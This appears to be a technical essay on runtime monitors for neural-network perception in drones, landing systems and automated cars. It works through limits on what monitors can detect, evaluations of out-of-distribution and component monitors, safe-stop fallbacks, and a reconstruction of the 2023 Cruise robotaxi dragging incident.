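Even a fast monitor is no help if it uses the same wrong position as the flight software. In December 2025, a fixed-wing drone on a test flight over Salisbury Plain in England flew outside its virtual fence because its navigation module was faulty. *Experimental Drone Variant 4J* (AAIB, 2026) explains that the fault also prevented the module from switching to another position source, such as GPS. A person on the ground confirmed that the drone had not strayed over a populated area and then terminated the flight. The drone descended vertically and was damaged beyond repair.

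The operator has since added a clear alert for the pilot and a way to switch to other position sources. A monitor meant to act without a pilot would need its own position source, as Torens and colleagues recommended for the safe operation monitor.

Designers can accidentally weaken this independence. In Cofer's demonstration, the monitor based on image processing could correct the position used by the satellite-based monitor. If glare or dirt caused an image-processing error, the correction could pass that error to the satellite-based monitor, which otherwise needed no camera.

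### Why a better rule cannot solve the silent landing

Faster hardware can shorten a delay, and a second receiver can correct a position error. The landing on an unseen child is a different kind of problem because the monitor may be working correctly when it happens.

Let s be a situation, including everything that happens up to the last moment when stopping would help. Let o(s) be the record of measurements that the monitor receives in that situation. Its verdict is a function M of this record, so its response to s is M(o(s)). Now take a safe situation s₁ and a harmful situation s₂ with the same record:

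o(s₁) = o(s₂), and therefore M(o(s₁)) = M(o(s₂)).

For the delivery drone, s₁ is a landing in an empty yard, and s₂ is the same landing with a child in the yard whom the network has missed. The position, height, speed and battery charge are the same in both, so the monitor stops both landings or neither. A more sophisticated rule or a faster computer changes the monitor M but not its observations o.

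Real measurements vary at random, so two situations may produce similar records without producing identical ones. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit for this case too. Applied to the landing, it uses three quantities:

- α is the probability that the monitor allows the landing when a missed child is in the yard.
- β is the probability that the monitor refuses the landing when the yard is empty.
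- δ measures how well the records distinguish the two situations. It is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event in the two situations, from 0 if the records are indistinguishable to 1 if they can be told apart perfectly.

The monitor allows the landing with probability 1 − β if the yard is empty and α if the child is there. Since "the monitor allows the landing" is an event that depends only on the record and any random choice by the monitor, these probabilities can differ by at most δ. So 1 − β ≤ α + δ, or

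α + β + δ ≥ 1.

If the operator wants the monitor to allow no more than 1 percent of the harmful landings, the limit determines how many safe ones it must refuse:

| How well the records distinguish the situations (δ) | Safe landings refused, at least |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99 percent |
| 0.5 | 49 percent |
| 0.9 | 9 percent |
| 0.99 | 0 percent |

If the monitor receives only position, height, speed and battery charge, δ is practically zero for a child lying still in the grass. A monitor that allows normal deliveries therefore also allows the landing that harms the child.

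### The silent landing in numbers

These landings do not have to be common to matter. Suppose the drone lands once an hour, a person is in the landing area in 1 of 1,000 landings, the network misses that person in 1 of 100 cases, and the landing then kills the person in 1 of 10 cases. The expected number of deaths per hour is

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/1,000,000.

This term, u in the risk formula, uses up the whole target of one death per million flight hours, leaving no allowance for fly-aways or needless terminations even if the boundary monitor never fails. If the network missed people half as often, half the target would remain, which would allow faults to send the drone over the boundary once in 500 hours.

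The result is sensitive to each assumption:

| Changed assumption | Deaths per million flight hours |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Two landings an hour | 2 |
| The network misses 13 percent of people | 13 |
| A person is in the landing area in 1 of 10 landings | 100 |

DLR obtained the 13 percent figure with a small network and single images. A delivery drone should do better, but nobody can assume a rate of 1 percent. The chance that someone is in the yard is even harder to estimate, because a recipient has a good reason to be there when a parcel arrives and a child may run out to see the drone.

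Flights that test the boundary provide almost no evidence about this risk. In the earlier example, 750 hours without a crossing were enough to support the allowed fault rate. At one landing an hour, those flights would include, on average, less than one landing with a person present. Even if the network missed 1 in 100 people, the chance of seeing any misses would be less than 1 percent.

### When a safety case can rest on the monitor alone

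Wan and colleagues also work out when a developer can retrain or replace an unverified component without repeating the safety argument. They consider a monitor that checks each proposed action before the machine carries it out. Their guarantee depends on three conditions:

- The monitor calculates a set of allowed actions that, with high probability, contains no dangerous action at all.
- The unverified component cannot act except through the monitor.
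- When the monitor refuses an action, a separately verified fallback takes over.

Rejecting every dangerous landing spot in a set is harder than rejecting any one of them. Suppose a check has a 5 percent chance of wrongly accepting any given dangerous spot, and the flight software proposes one spot after another until the check accepts one. If ten spots are all dangerous and the errors are independent, the chance that the check accepts one of them is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. With 50 such spots, it is 92 percent. This can happen in an ordinary search for a landing place, since software normally tries the next spot after a refusal.

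The guarantee also fails if commands can reach the motors without passing through the fence software. In the system that Ramos Silva and Burke built, another control program can send the drone commands this way. An operator who wanted to rely on such a fence would have to close that route.

If all three conditions hold, the probability that the machine breaks its safety requirement at some point during the operation is at most

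Γ + Σεₜ + η.

Here Γ is the probability that the true situation ever falls outside the monitor's estimated range of possible situations, for example because the position error is larger than assumed. Each εₜ is the probability that the monitor miscalculates the allowed set at step t, and η is the remaining risk in the separately verified parts, including the fallback. If a fixed calculation always produces a correct set for the estimated range, every εₜ is zero, and the bound depends only on measurement quality and the verified parts. It holds for any network, even one designed to find gaps in the monitor.

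The delivery drone's boundary can come close to this. The drone must never reach the town, and the monitor can calculate from its position, speed and height whether terminating the flight would still bring it down in time. Retraining the network would not affect that calculation.

The theorem covers only violations of the stated requirement, so it leaves out harm from the fallback, such as deaths on the farmland from terminations, unless the requirement includes that harm. Monitoring is better suited to an aircraft whose fallback is to stop on an empty taxiway, because an extra stop there does much less harm.

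The farmyard does not meet the condition on allowed actions, because whether landing there is safe depends on a person whom the monitor cannot detect. If the monitor allows landing whenever its measurements look normal, the set of allowed actions will sometimes include a deadly one. The monitor can prevent this only by forbidding landing wherever someone might be.

### Changing the sensors, the limits or the delivery

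The operator can try to increase δ by adding another sensor. Suppose a simple heat sensor responds to 95 percent of the people the network misses, and also to 10 percent of empty yards. Then α is 0.05 and β is 0.10, so δ is at least 0.85. The silent risk would fall from 1 death per million hours to 0.05, but the drone would skip one safe delivery in ten.

Farm animals, warm engines and sunlit concrete could make the false alarms much more frequent. The heat sensor might also miss the same people as the network, for example a child under a tarpaulin. If engineers need a second neural network to interpret the heat image, they have another unverified component. Cofer raises this as a potential problem for the whole approach, asking whether monitors and backups can be easier to verify than the network. Checks on the network's own images and outputs also add information, but they too may be no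 easier to verify.

Stricter limits on position, height and speed can make harm less frequent or less severe, but they do not separate the two landings, because a gentle landing on a child can stay within them too. Slowing the 5-kilogram drone's descent from 3 metres per second to 1 cuts its impact energy from 22.5 joules to 2.5. Both figures are far below the 175 joules in EASA's guidance, so the spinning propellers may be the greater danger, and a slower descent does not remove it. Halving the number of landings per hour halves the risk per hour but leaves the risk per delivery unchanged.

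The most reliable remedy is to change the delivery so that missing a person does not lead to harm. Wan and colleagues point out that a system can be safe without determining what it cannot observe. Its designers can exclude the harmful situation in advance, allow only actions that are safe whether or not that situation holds, or have the system hand over to the fallback.

A locked enclosure around the landing place would prevent the harmful situation, but the safety of the landing would then depend on the fence and on people keeping the gate shut. The monitor could check a switch on the gate, but the switch would not detect a child who had climbed over the fence or was already inside. Without an enclosure, the drone could carry the parcel back to the depot, which is a suitable fallback but can't be the routine outcome for a delivery service.

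Hovering 20 metres up and lowering the parcel slowly on a line would be acceptable in both situations. The monitor could then enforce a simple rule that the drone must not go below 20 metres except at the depot. If a network error made the drone descend towards a child, it would break this rule while still about 20 metres up. The drone would then have to climb or hover, because cutting its motors would drop it on the child.

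The drone could still fall because of an ordinary fault. Suppose it falls once in 1,000 hours, hovers for one minute per delivery, and kills anyone directly below. If someone stands there during 1 in 1,000 deliveries, the expected number of deaths is about 0.017 per million deliveries. If recipients stand there during 1 in 10, the expected number rises to 1.7 per million, which is above the target again if the drone makes one delivery an hour. The operator would still have to keep people away from the spot below the drone, but would no longer depend on the network to detect them.

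## Monitors that watch the perception component itself

The delivery drone does not need to detect a child in the yard if it lowers its parcel on a line, but if it has to land, the operator needs a warning if the network may have missed someone. An operation monitor cannot give that warning without access to the camera. A component monitor has that access, so its records of an empty yard can differ from its records of a yard with an undetected child, and δ, which measures that difference, can be nonzero.

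The monitor still cannot check directly whether someone is there, so it looks for indirect signs of trouble, such as a height outside the network's design range, an image unlike the training images, unusual internal values, or a disagreement with a second source of information. Only measurements can show how often these signs appear when the network misses a person.

### Checking the flying conditions and the image

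The simplest component monitor checks whether the network is working within its operational design domain. In DLR's trial with mannequins, Torens and colleagues limited the height (20 to 50 metres), speed and camera angle, because a person covers fewer pixels from higher up, fast flight can blur the image, and a tilted camera changes a person's outline. They wrote the limits as RTLola rules and calculated the height above ground using a terrain map. Virtual fences confined the task to the airfield, where the background hardly varied.

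Engineers can verify these rules the same way they verify the delivery drone's boundary rule. It is much harder to verify the underlying assumption that the network works well whenever the conditions hold.

The researchers examined this assumption after the flights by sorting the labelled images. Six of the twelve flights deliberately broke at least one limit, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. When the researchers left out images from outside the domain, the share of the network's detections that were correct rose from 74 to 96 percent, and the share of mannequins it found rose from 51 to 87 percent.

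The size of this gain depends on how many flights the researchers planned outside the domain. The check doesn't help a drone that stays inside the domain, where the network finds 87 percent without it. The network missed the other 13 percent while the drone was within every limit, so the domain monitor would have caught none of those misses.

Every landing also leaves this domain, which excludes heights below 20 metres. At 3 metres per second, the drone takes almost seven seconds to descend the last 20 metres, and the monitor would mark the network's output as untrustworthy the whole time. The developers would have to extend the domain with images from lower heights. Otherwise the drone would have no trustworthy way to detect a child who runs into the yard during those seconds.

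A camera can also deliver a poor image under permitted conditions, for instance through a dirty lens. DLR's second monitor therefore calculated four properties of each image: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (which is low when contrast is low) and the share of pixels on edges. It compared these with the values in the training images. This is a form of out-of-distribution detection, the search for inputs unlike the training data. Such a monitor can set limits for each property separately, or it can combine them in a single number, the Mahalanobis distance:

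d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

Here x is the list of the image's four properties, μ is their average over the training images, and Σ describes how they vary together. If bright training images usually contain many edges, a bright image with few edges gets a large distance even if neither value is extreme by itself. The monitor rejects images whose distance is above a cutoff. A lower cutoff rejects more bad images but also makes the detector unavailable more often.

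On the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed. The edge value stayed at or below 0.01 with the tape and at or above 0.1 without it, so any cutoff between the two would have detected the blur every time. The result is convincing for one severe fault the researchers knew about in advance. But a child lying in the grass takes up a small part of the image and barely changes its average brightness or its number of edges.

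The software marked a detection as trustworthy only if both monitors accepted the conditions and the image, and it displayed the result to a person on the ground. The software was not connected to the autopilot, so the flights did not test whether an alarm would have stopped a landing in time.

### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Checks on the conditions and the image can find only errors that come with something unusual. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a monitor should look for wrong outputs instead. They define the network's scope as the set of inputs x for which the network's answer f(x) equals the correct answer Ω(x). A perfect monitor would accept exactly these inputs, while a perfect out-of-distribution detector would accept exactly the inputs from the training distribution, including some that the network gets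 wrong.

Their examples come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. When they made a photograph of a cat four times as bright, the network still classified it correctly, but an out-of-distribution detector would reject that answer because the photograph no longer resembled the training images. The detector would accept the same network's answer for an unaltered photograph of a frog, which the network classified as a ship.

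In the farmyard, fresh snow may be new to the network, but a person in a dark coat stands out against it. A child in summer grass may be hard to detect even if the training set contains thousands of pictures of it.

It is also unclear how much an image must change before a detector should treat it as unusual. The network classified 93.7 percent of the unaltered photographs correctly, 80.4 percent at twice the brightness and 37.9 percent at four times. A detector that rejected every image at twice the brightness would discard about four correct answers for each error it removed.

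Guérin and colleagues then simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, using their knowledge of where each test image came from. They tested it with two networks and 27 sets of unusual images. Some sets showed only objects from categories that the network had never learned, so every answer about them was wrong and the detector caught them all. The detector still typically missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors in these tests, because the network also made errors on ordinary images. It missed a larger share when the unusual images were blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, a 2024 study of alarm thresholds, also judges a monitor by whether it rejects wrong answers and accepts correct ones, whether or not the image is unusual.

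The distinction also led to a small practical improvement. Developers usually fit a monitor to all the training images, including those the network gets wrong (127 of 50,000 for one network). When Guérin and colleagues left such images out, one monitor caught 77 percent of errors instead of 75 percent, and the share of its alarms that were correct barely changed.

### Internal values and uncertainty estimates

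To catch errors on ordinary images, a monitor needs information about how the network processed the image, because two networks can react differently to the same image even if they learned from the same data. Some monitors record the range of internal values that the training images produce in one layer, then raise an alarm if a new image produces values outside that range. Ferreira and colleagues report that researchers have not agreed on which layer to monitor, and that different methods work best on different datasets.

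Other monitors estimate how uncertain the network's answer is. The network's own confidence scores are a poor measure of this, because the last step of the calculation only scales them to add up to 1. A popular alternative is Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network on the same image several times, each time with a different random set of its units switched off. If the answers vary widely, the monitor treats the result as uncertain.

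Running the network repeatedly takes time, and its altered copies may all give the same wrong answer. According to Ferreira and colleagues, methods with provably accurate uncertainty estimates are too slow for real-time use, while faster approximations are not reliable enough for safety-critical systems.

A more recent monitor checks whether the network has found the features it needs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) trained a network to locate the four corners of a runway, then broke its internal values down into 512 recurring patterns. Some patterns matched runway edges or markings, and others matched the look of a particular simulator. About 82 percent of the network's reliance was on patterns that occurred equally often in all four image sources, which is consistent with the network having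 learned about runways.

The monitor accepts an image only if enough useful patterns are present. With 34 of the 512 patterns, the probability that it rated a random image with a runway above a random image without one was 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In the images without a runway, all four corners lay outside the frame, so the test showed that the monitor could recognise a missing runway, but not whether it could recognise a badly placed corner.

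This method works better for detecting runways than for detecting people in a farmyard. An aircraft on final approach should have a runway in view, so missing runway patterns in the network's internal values are a reason for alarm. In a farmyard, the patterns that match a person are missing both when nobody is there and when the network has completely overlooked a child, so their absence can't distinguish the two cases.

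### Comparing the output with something else

A monitor can also compare the network's output with known facts, a second sensor or another network. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a method from satellite navigation, in which a receiver with signals from more satellites than it needs checks whether they all agree on one position.

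The corners of a runway allow a similar check. Four corners give eight image coordinates, but six numbers are enough to describe the aircraft's position and orientation. If the network puts one corner in the wrong place, there is usually no position and orientation from which a runway of the known size would produce all four detected corners. The monitor compares the mismatch between the detected corners and the best-fitting view of the runway with the errors the network predicts for its own measurements. If the predicted errors are too small, the monitor raises so many alarms that the system may become unusable, and if they are too large, it could miss real errors.

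*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) uses related methods to calculate an upper limit on the position error during flight, which the aircraft can compare with the largest error it can tolerate. Both methods need a known shape, but the people in a farmyard do not stand in a known pattern.

In *A Concept for Increasing Trustworthiness in Deep Learning Perception for UAS*, Schmidt, Rüter and colleagues propose comparing a drone's perception with a trusted map. Their software would first correct the drone's satellite-based position, which can be several metres off, by finding the part of the map that best matches the image. It would then compare the perceived buildings and streets with those on the map, pixel by pixel.

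A map does not show people, so the software would use the surroundings to rate how plausible each detected person is. In the paper's example, a person on a pavement gets a plausibility of 80 percent and a person on a roof gets 10 percent. The researchers set these values by hand and have not yet evaluated the concept numerically. The check might remove some false detections, but it cannot find people the network missed, because it only rates detections. A low rating could also lead the flight software to ignore someone who is on a roof.

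A second sensor, such as a laser scanner, would provide new information about the yard, but it would also add weight and use power, which shortens the flight. A second network can use the existing camera, but the benefit depends on how often both networks miss the same people. If each network misses 1 person in 100 and their misses are independent, both miss the same person once in 10,000 cases. If a fifth of the people that one network misses are also missed by the other, for example because they are under a tarpaulin, both miss 1 person in 500. The earlier estimate of one silent-landing death per million hours would fall to 0.01 with independent misses and to 0.2 with this overlap.

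### Three monitors in an emergency landing system

In *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022) tested component monitors on a landing task. If a drone failed over a city, a network would label each pixel of a camera image as road, building, tree, low vegetation or another category. Software would then look for places with no road, car or building within about two metres and rank them. A monitor would check the places in that order until it accepted one. If it rejected them all, the drone would stop its motors and open a parachute where it was.

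The system was not designed to avoid people, because the drone would use a parachute at the chosen place too. It therefore addressed a different danger from the one in the farmyard.

The researchers tried three monitoring methods. The network normally worked on a reduced image, because the full image took about a minute to process. The first method, "local high definition", ran the same network on the full-resolution patch around each candidate place. The second, which they used together with the first, rejected a place if the network gave substantial scores to both safe and unsafe categories for the same pixel. The third was Monte Carlo dropout with ten repetitions.

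To measure the benefit, the researchers gave each landing place a hazard score based on hand-labelled images. A place with any road, car or building in it scored 1, and all others scored between 0 and 0.5. The safety gain was the average reduction in this score compared with opening the parachute on the spot. These are the results for the high-definition monitor on 70 test images, with and without artificial disturbances:

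| Images | Gain from the network alone | Extra gain from the monitor | Unsafe places rejected | Safe places rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.50 | 0.14 | 82% | 11% |
| Changed brightness | 0.40 | 0.14 | 86% | 17% |
| Fog | 0.33 | 0.10 | 66% | 20% |
| Motion blur | 0.32 | 0.03 | 94% | 51% |

Under every condition, choosing a landing place was better on average than opening the parachute immediately, though most of the benefit came from the network rather than the monitor. The comparison is approximate because the camera was angled forward and did not show the ground directly below the drone, so the researchers used the bottom centre of the image instead.

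More cautious monitoring did not always help. On unaltered images, the check for mixed categories raised the share of unsafe places rejected from 82 to 90 percent, but the total gain fell from 0.646 to 0.625. The check also rejected more safe places, which sometimes left the drone with a worse option. Dropout made little difference and increased the monitoring time from about 2 seconds to 35. Guerin and colleagues suspect dropout had little effect because their network had only two layers suited to it.

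They concluded that existing monitors were not yet robust enough for critical systems, and that giving them richer information was the most promising way to improve them. Their best monitor used full resolution, which gave it details that the network had not received the first time. But it still relied on the same network, so it would probably repeat any error unrelated to resolution.

### Hazards removed and availability lost

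A monitor can catch most of a network's errors and still do little for safety, because some errors are harmless and some alarms make things worse. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, therefore score the whole system. Let S be its average safety and M its average progress with the mission. They define three measures:

- Safety gain = S with the monitor − S without it
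- Residual hazard = S with perfect perception − S with the monitor
- Availability cost = M without the monitor − M with it

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the total hazard that perception errors cause. A monitor that rejects everything can achieve a high safety gain, but it also has a high availability cost because the machine no longer does its job.

In one of their experiments, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars in front of a simulated car. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, sun flare and faulty pixels. Their monitor stopped the car if the image lost contrast or if detected objects appeared too suddenly. On individual images, it caught about three quarters of the errors and wrongly rejected 6.5 percent of the images. Without the monitor, the car hit the pedestrian in 15 percent of the runs. The monitor prevented only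 half of these accidents and reduced the car's driving time by 80 percent.

Driving time was lost partly because a stopped car in the simulation never started again, whereas a real car could check the road and drive on. Even so, a small false-alarm rate per image can become a large rate per journey, because a journey contains thousands of images.

The researchers also rescored the high-definition monitor from the emergency landing system. It removed about 80 percent of the hazard when judged by individual landing places, but about a third when judged by where the drone finally landed.

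The harm from a false alarm depends on how the delivery drone responds. Suppose a component monitor raises a false alarm at one landing in ten. If the drone takes the parcel back to the depot, the operator loses a tenth of the deliveries. If the drone cuts its motors instead, then at one landing an hour the false alarms alone cause 0.1 × 0.00005 deaths per hour. This is five deaths per million hours, five times the target, even if nobody is near the yard. An alarm about perception should therefore cancel the landing and leave the motors running.

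### Sorting monitors by the threat they address

Different research communities developed these monitors, often without using the same definitions. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort them by the threat that each one addresses:

| Threat | Monitor | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions are outside the design domain. | Domain monitor | Position, speed, weather and similar measurements, or the image |
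| The conditions are permitted, but the input is unlike the training data. | Out-of-distribution monitor | The input and data about it |
| The input is ordinary, but the network gets it wrong. | Out-of-model-scope monitor | The network's internal values or outputs |

Under this scheme, many methods introduced as out-of-distribution detectors count as out-of-model-scope monitors because they examine the network's internal values. Dario and colleagues make this distinction because an unusual internal value could come either from an unusual image or from the network misinterpreting an ordinary one.

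They tested the framework on runway detection during landing, with a small YOLO detector and 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways not used in training. The domain monitor checked whether the aircraft was inside a standard approach cone and pointing roughly at the runway. The out-of-distribution monitor used DLR's four image properties. The out-of-model-scope monitor checked whether values from the network's last layer fell within the range produced by correct detections in training. An output counted as wrong if the detector missed the runway, reported a false one or drew its box too inaccurately.

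The first three columns of figures give percentages of all images. The last column, calculated from these, gives the share of wrong outputs among those that the monitors accepted.

| Monitors | Wrong outputs rejected | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected | Errors among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| Domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
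| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| Domain and out-of-model-scope | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 17.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

Together, the three monitors rejected about half of the wrong outputs, but they also rejected 41 percent of all images. Rejecting that many images at random would have removed 41 percent of the errors. The outputs that the monitors accepted were wrong almost as often as outputs without any monitoring.

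Which of these figures matters depends on what the delivery drone does after a rejection. If it went home every time, monitors like these would roughly halve the number of harmful landings. If it kept trying other yards until the monitors accepted one, the risk per delivery would fall by only about an eighth.

The measures α and β from the silent landing lead to the same conclusion. The monitors accepted 10.5/20.2, or 52 percent, of the wrong outputs (α) and rejected 31.1/79.8, or 39 percent, of the correct ones (β). Their separation, 1 − α − β, was therefore only about 0.09, compared with 0.85 for the imaginary heat sensor. On unaltered images, the high-definition monitor from the emergency landing system reached about 0.71. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the results are consistent with the view that new information helps a monitor more than further statistics on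 the information it already has.

The domain monitor also helped much less here than in DLR's trial. The runway detector was wrong on about 22 percent of the images outside its domain and 20 percent of those inside, so removing the outside images made little difference. DLR's detector became much worse outside its limits. The usefulness of a domain monitor depends on how much worse the network performs outside its domain, and developers have to measure that for each network.

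The researchers then added fog, blur and noise to the images and changed their brightness. In the thickest fog, the out-of-distribution monitor caught 96 percent of the wrong outputs, but it also rejected 94 percent of the correct ones. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such conditions are rare, though it may not be acceptable in places where thick fog is common.

The same monitor caught only 16 percent of the errors under a medium "frosted glass" blur, which apparently left the four image properties close to normal. The out-of-model-scope monitor caught only 6 percent of the errors under the strongest noise, perhaps because the noise also disturbed the internal values it relied on. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend removing clearly unusual images before using that monitor.

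They chose simple monitors to illustrate the framework, so better ones should achieve more. They conclude that these monitors reject too many correct outputs for use in safety-critical systems.

### A second layer or another unverified function

The main argument for component monitors is that some can detect a silent failure before the drone descends. A monitor that caught half of the misses would halve the risk from silent landings, as long as the drone took the parcel home after each alarm. EASA also asks developers, in its guidance on machine learning, to monitor a network's inputs and outputs. Checks for height, speed and a blurred lens are simple enough to verify, and they prevent the drone from relying on the network in conditions where it is known to perform badly.

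The argument against these monitors is that the more capable ones are as hard to verify as the network. Many learn from the same training images, so a gap in those images can affect both the monitor and the network. Ferreira and colleagues warn that a separately trained monitor may also introduce its own errors, because it may not learn the same features as the network it checks. When they tested several published methods, they found the results unsatisfactory despite the good figures in the original papers.

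Testing such a monitor requires examples of the network's failures, which are scarce if the network is good. To show with 95 percent confidence that a monitor overlooks fewer than 1 in 10 of the network's misses, a developer has to test it on about 30 misses, and it has to catch them all. If the network misses 1 person in 100, the developer needs about 3,000 people in varied situations to get 30 misses. If the monitor passes, the network and monitor together overlook fewer than 1 person in 1,000. Showing that a network achieves this rate by itself would take a test of the same size, so the monitor may improve the system but, unlike an operation monitor, does not make it easier to verify.

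The two positions are compatible if the operator trusts the monitor only as far as the tests support. The operator can reasonably cancel a landing when an unverified component monitor raises an alarm, because a cancelled delivery does little harm. To land because the monitor has raised no alarm, the operator needs evidence that the monitor rarely misses the network's errors on farmyards like the one below.

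That evidence also no longer applies once developers retrain the network. Guerin and colleagues caution that a monitor's performance with one model does not guarantee the same performance with another. If the design domain stays the same, the operator can keep the height and speed rules, but has to repeat the tests of how well the network performs within those limits and how many of its remaining errors the monitor catches.

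## Operations in which stopping is not safe

The delivery drone can cancel a landing and fly on, but every flight must eventually end. Its operator chose a route entirely over thinly populated farmland, so terminating the flight does little harm wherever the monitor triggers it. Over a concert, or with passengers on board, termination could be the most dangerous event of the flight.

### What makes a stop safe

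An operator can rely on stopping only if three conditions hold:

1. There is a stopped state in which the machine can remain without endangering anyone.
2. The machine can reach that state from every point of the operation without the suspect component.
3. Stopping is safer than continuing, counting the way there and everything that happens afterwards.

Suppose the delivery drone's network fails above an open-air concert with one person per two square metres. The drone's lethal area of 10 square metres contains five people, so h_in is 5, while an escape into the town causes 0.02 deaths on average. Flying on would be 250 times safer even if the drone were certain to reach the town. At 20 metres per second, the drone would cross a crowd 100 metres wide in five seconds, so the monitor should wait until then before stopping the flight. If the motors have failed, the drone cannot fly on, and only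 a route that avoids the crowd would have helped.

Cutting an air taxi's motors in flight would kill the people on board, so with four people and no parachute, h_in is about 4. SORA's target excludes people involved in the operation, but if a designer applied the same limit to passengers, the taxi could terminate at most one flight in 4 million hours. The taxi also cannot hover for long, so it needs prepared landing pads. If pads are 10 kilometres apart along the route, a taxi flying at 50 metres per second is never more than about 100 seconds from one, and it can find the pad by satellite navigation without a camera. This works as long as the taxi keeps enough charge and staff keep the pads clear.

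A car that stops on the road may be hit by other traffic. At 108 kilometres per hour, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 109 metres to stop. If a bend hides a stationary car until the last 80 metres, the driver hits it at about 73 kilometres per hour.

FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024) classifies the manoeuvres that bring a car to this state, of which the straight stop and the in-lane stop are the simplest. A car that brakes from 108 kilometres per hour at 4 metres per second squared travels 112 metres before it stops. If it doesn't steer on a bend with a radius of 800 metres, it ends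 up almost 8 metres to the side of its lane. Safer stopping places tend to require more perception. To stay in its lane, the car has to detect where the lane runs, and to use the hard shoulder, it has to detect whether anyone is already there.

A car may therefore need several fallback states. The 2021 paper *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues for a hierarchy of them to cope with different kinds of degradation. A car with a flat tyre but working cameras can look for a parking space, while one that has lost its cameras may only be able to brake.

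### Choosing a landing place with a neural network

A drone over a city often has no empty ground within reach, so several research teams have tried to make the drone find some during the emergency. GMV's *Artificial Intelligence in unmanned aircraft systems* (2021) describes SAFE-Term, a project of two Spanish companies for large, long-endurance drones. The system takes over when the pilot has lost control, contingency procedures have failed and the drone cannot reach any termination area chosen before the flight. Neural networks classify the terrain in optical and infrared images, and the drone heads for the area that looks safest.

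GMV reports an accuracy of 90 percent and a false-positive rate below 5 percent, with most false positives on paths and country roads between woods. It considers these errors harmless because they still keep the drone away from populated places. That is reasonable when the alternative is a town, but a country road can have a car on it. The images were synthetic, and the accuracy figure measures correctly classified terrain rather than safe landings. In tests by Guerin and colleagues, choosing a landing place with a network was better on average than opening the parachute at once, which supports the general idea.

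The difficulty is that the measure meant to limit the harm of a failure now depends on learned perception itself. Suppose 5,000 people per square kilometre live in the city, 5 per square kilometre are in its emptiest places, and a wrong choice is as dangerous as falling at random. With the delivery drone's lethal area and the target of one death per million hours, the network's error rate determines how often the drone may have an emergency:

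| Landing place | Deaths per emergency | Allowed emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Wherever the drone happens to be | 0.05 | 1 in 50,000 hours |
| Network chooses, 10 percent wrong | 0.005 | 1 in 5,000 hours |
| Network chooses, 1 percent wrong | 0.00055 | 1 in 550 hours |
| Network chooses, never wrong | 0.00005 | 1 in 50 hours |

A mediocre network is therefore worth having. It is also easier to test than one the drone uses on every flight, because about 30 correct choices in a row are enough to support the claim that its error rate is below 10 percent. But the test scenes have to resemble real emergencies, in which the drone may be spinning or flying through smoke.

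The calculation also assumes that the cause of the emergency does not impair the landing network. That is plausible for a broken motor, but if low sun has blinded the drone's navigation camera, the landing network will probably receive the same bad images. If half of all emergencies had such a shared cause and the network then chose no better than chance, there would be at least 0.025 deaths per emergency, even if the network made no errors in the other half. That is half the risk of always choosing a landing site at random.

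A monitor can check the landing network, but if it rejects every place, the drone still has to come down and needs a last resort that works without a camera. For this, the operator can choose termination areas before the flight and plan a route that always keeps one of them within reach. SAFE-Term's network is meant for cases in which this plan has failed.

### A robotaxi that moved after it had stopped

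On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a woman in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her along the street. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. Times are in seconds from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

| Time (s) | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | A human-driven car in the next lane hits the woman. |
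| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane. |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 30 kilometres per hour. |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi comes to a stop with her underneath. |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over. |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect while the car is still moving. |
| 5.8 | Unusual wheel slip triggers a gradual stop. |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi stops for good, about 6 metres further on. |

The woman survived with severe injuries. The car was stationary after 1.78 seconds, and leaving it there would have prevented the dragging. The software moved the car because it was programmed to look for a better place to stop. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), a collision detection subsystem determined whether the car would pull over or stay put, based partly on the location of the impact. The subsystem classified this frontal collision as a side impact, for which pulling over was the planned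 response.

Carrier Management (2024) reports that the engineering consultancy Exponent traced the manoeuvre to software errors about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was. Koopman adds that a side camera showed her lower legs throughout and that the software briefly detected them without classifying them. His later paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), points out that the software had kept no record of having just run over a presumed pedestrian. Exponent found no hardware or software fault in the usual sense.

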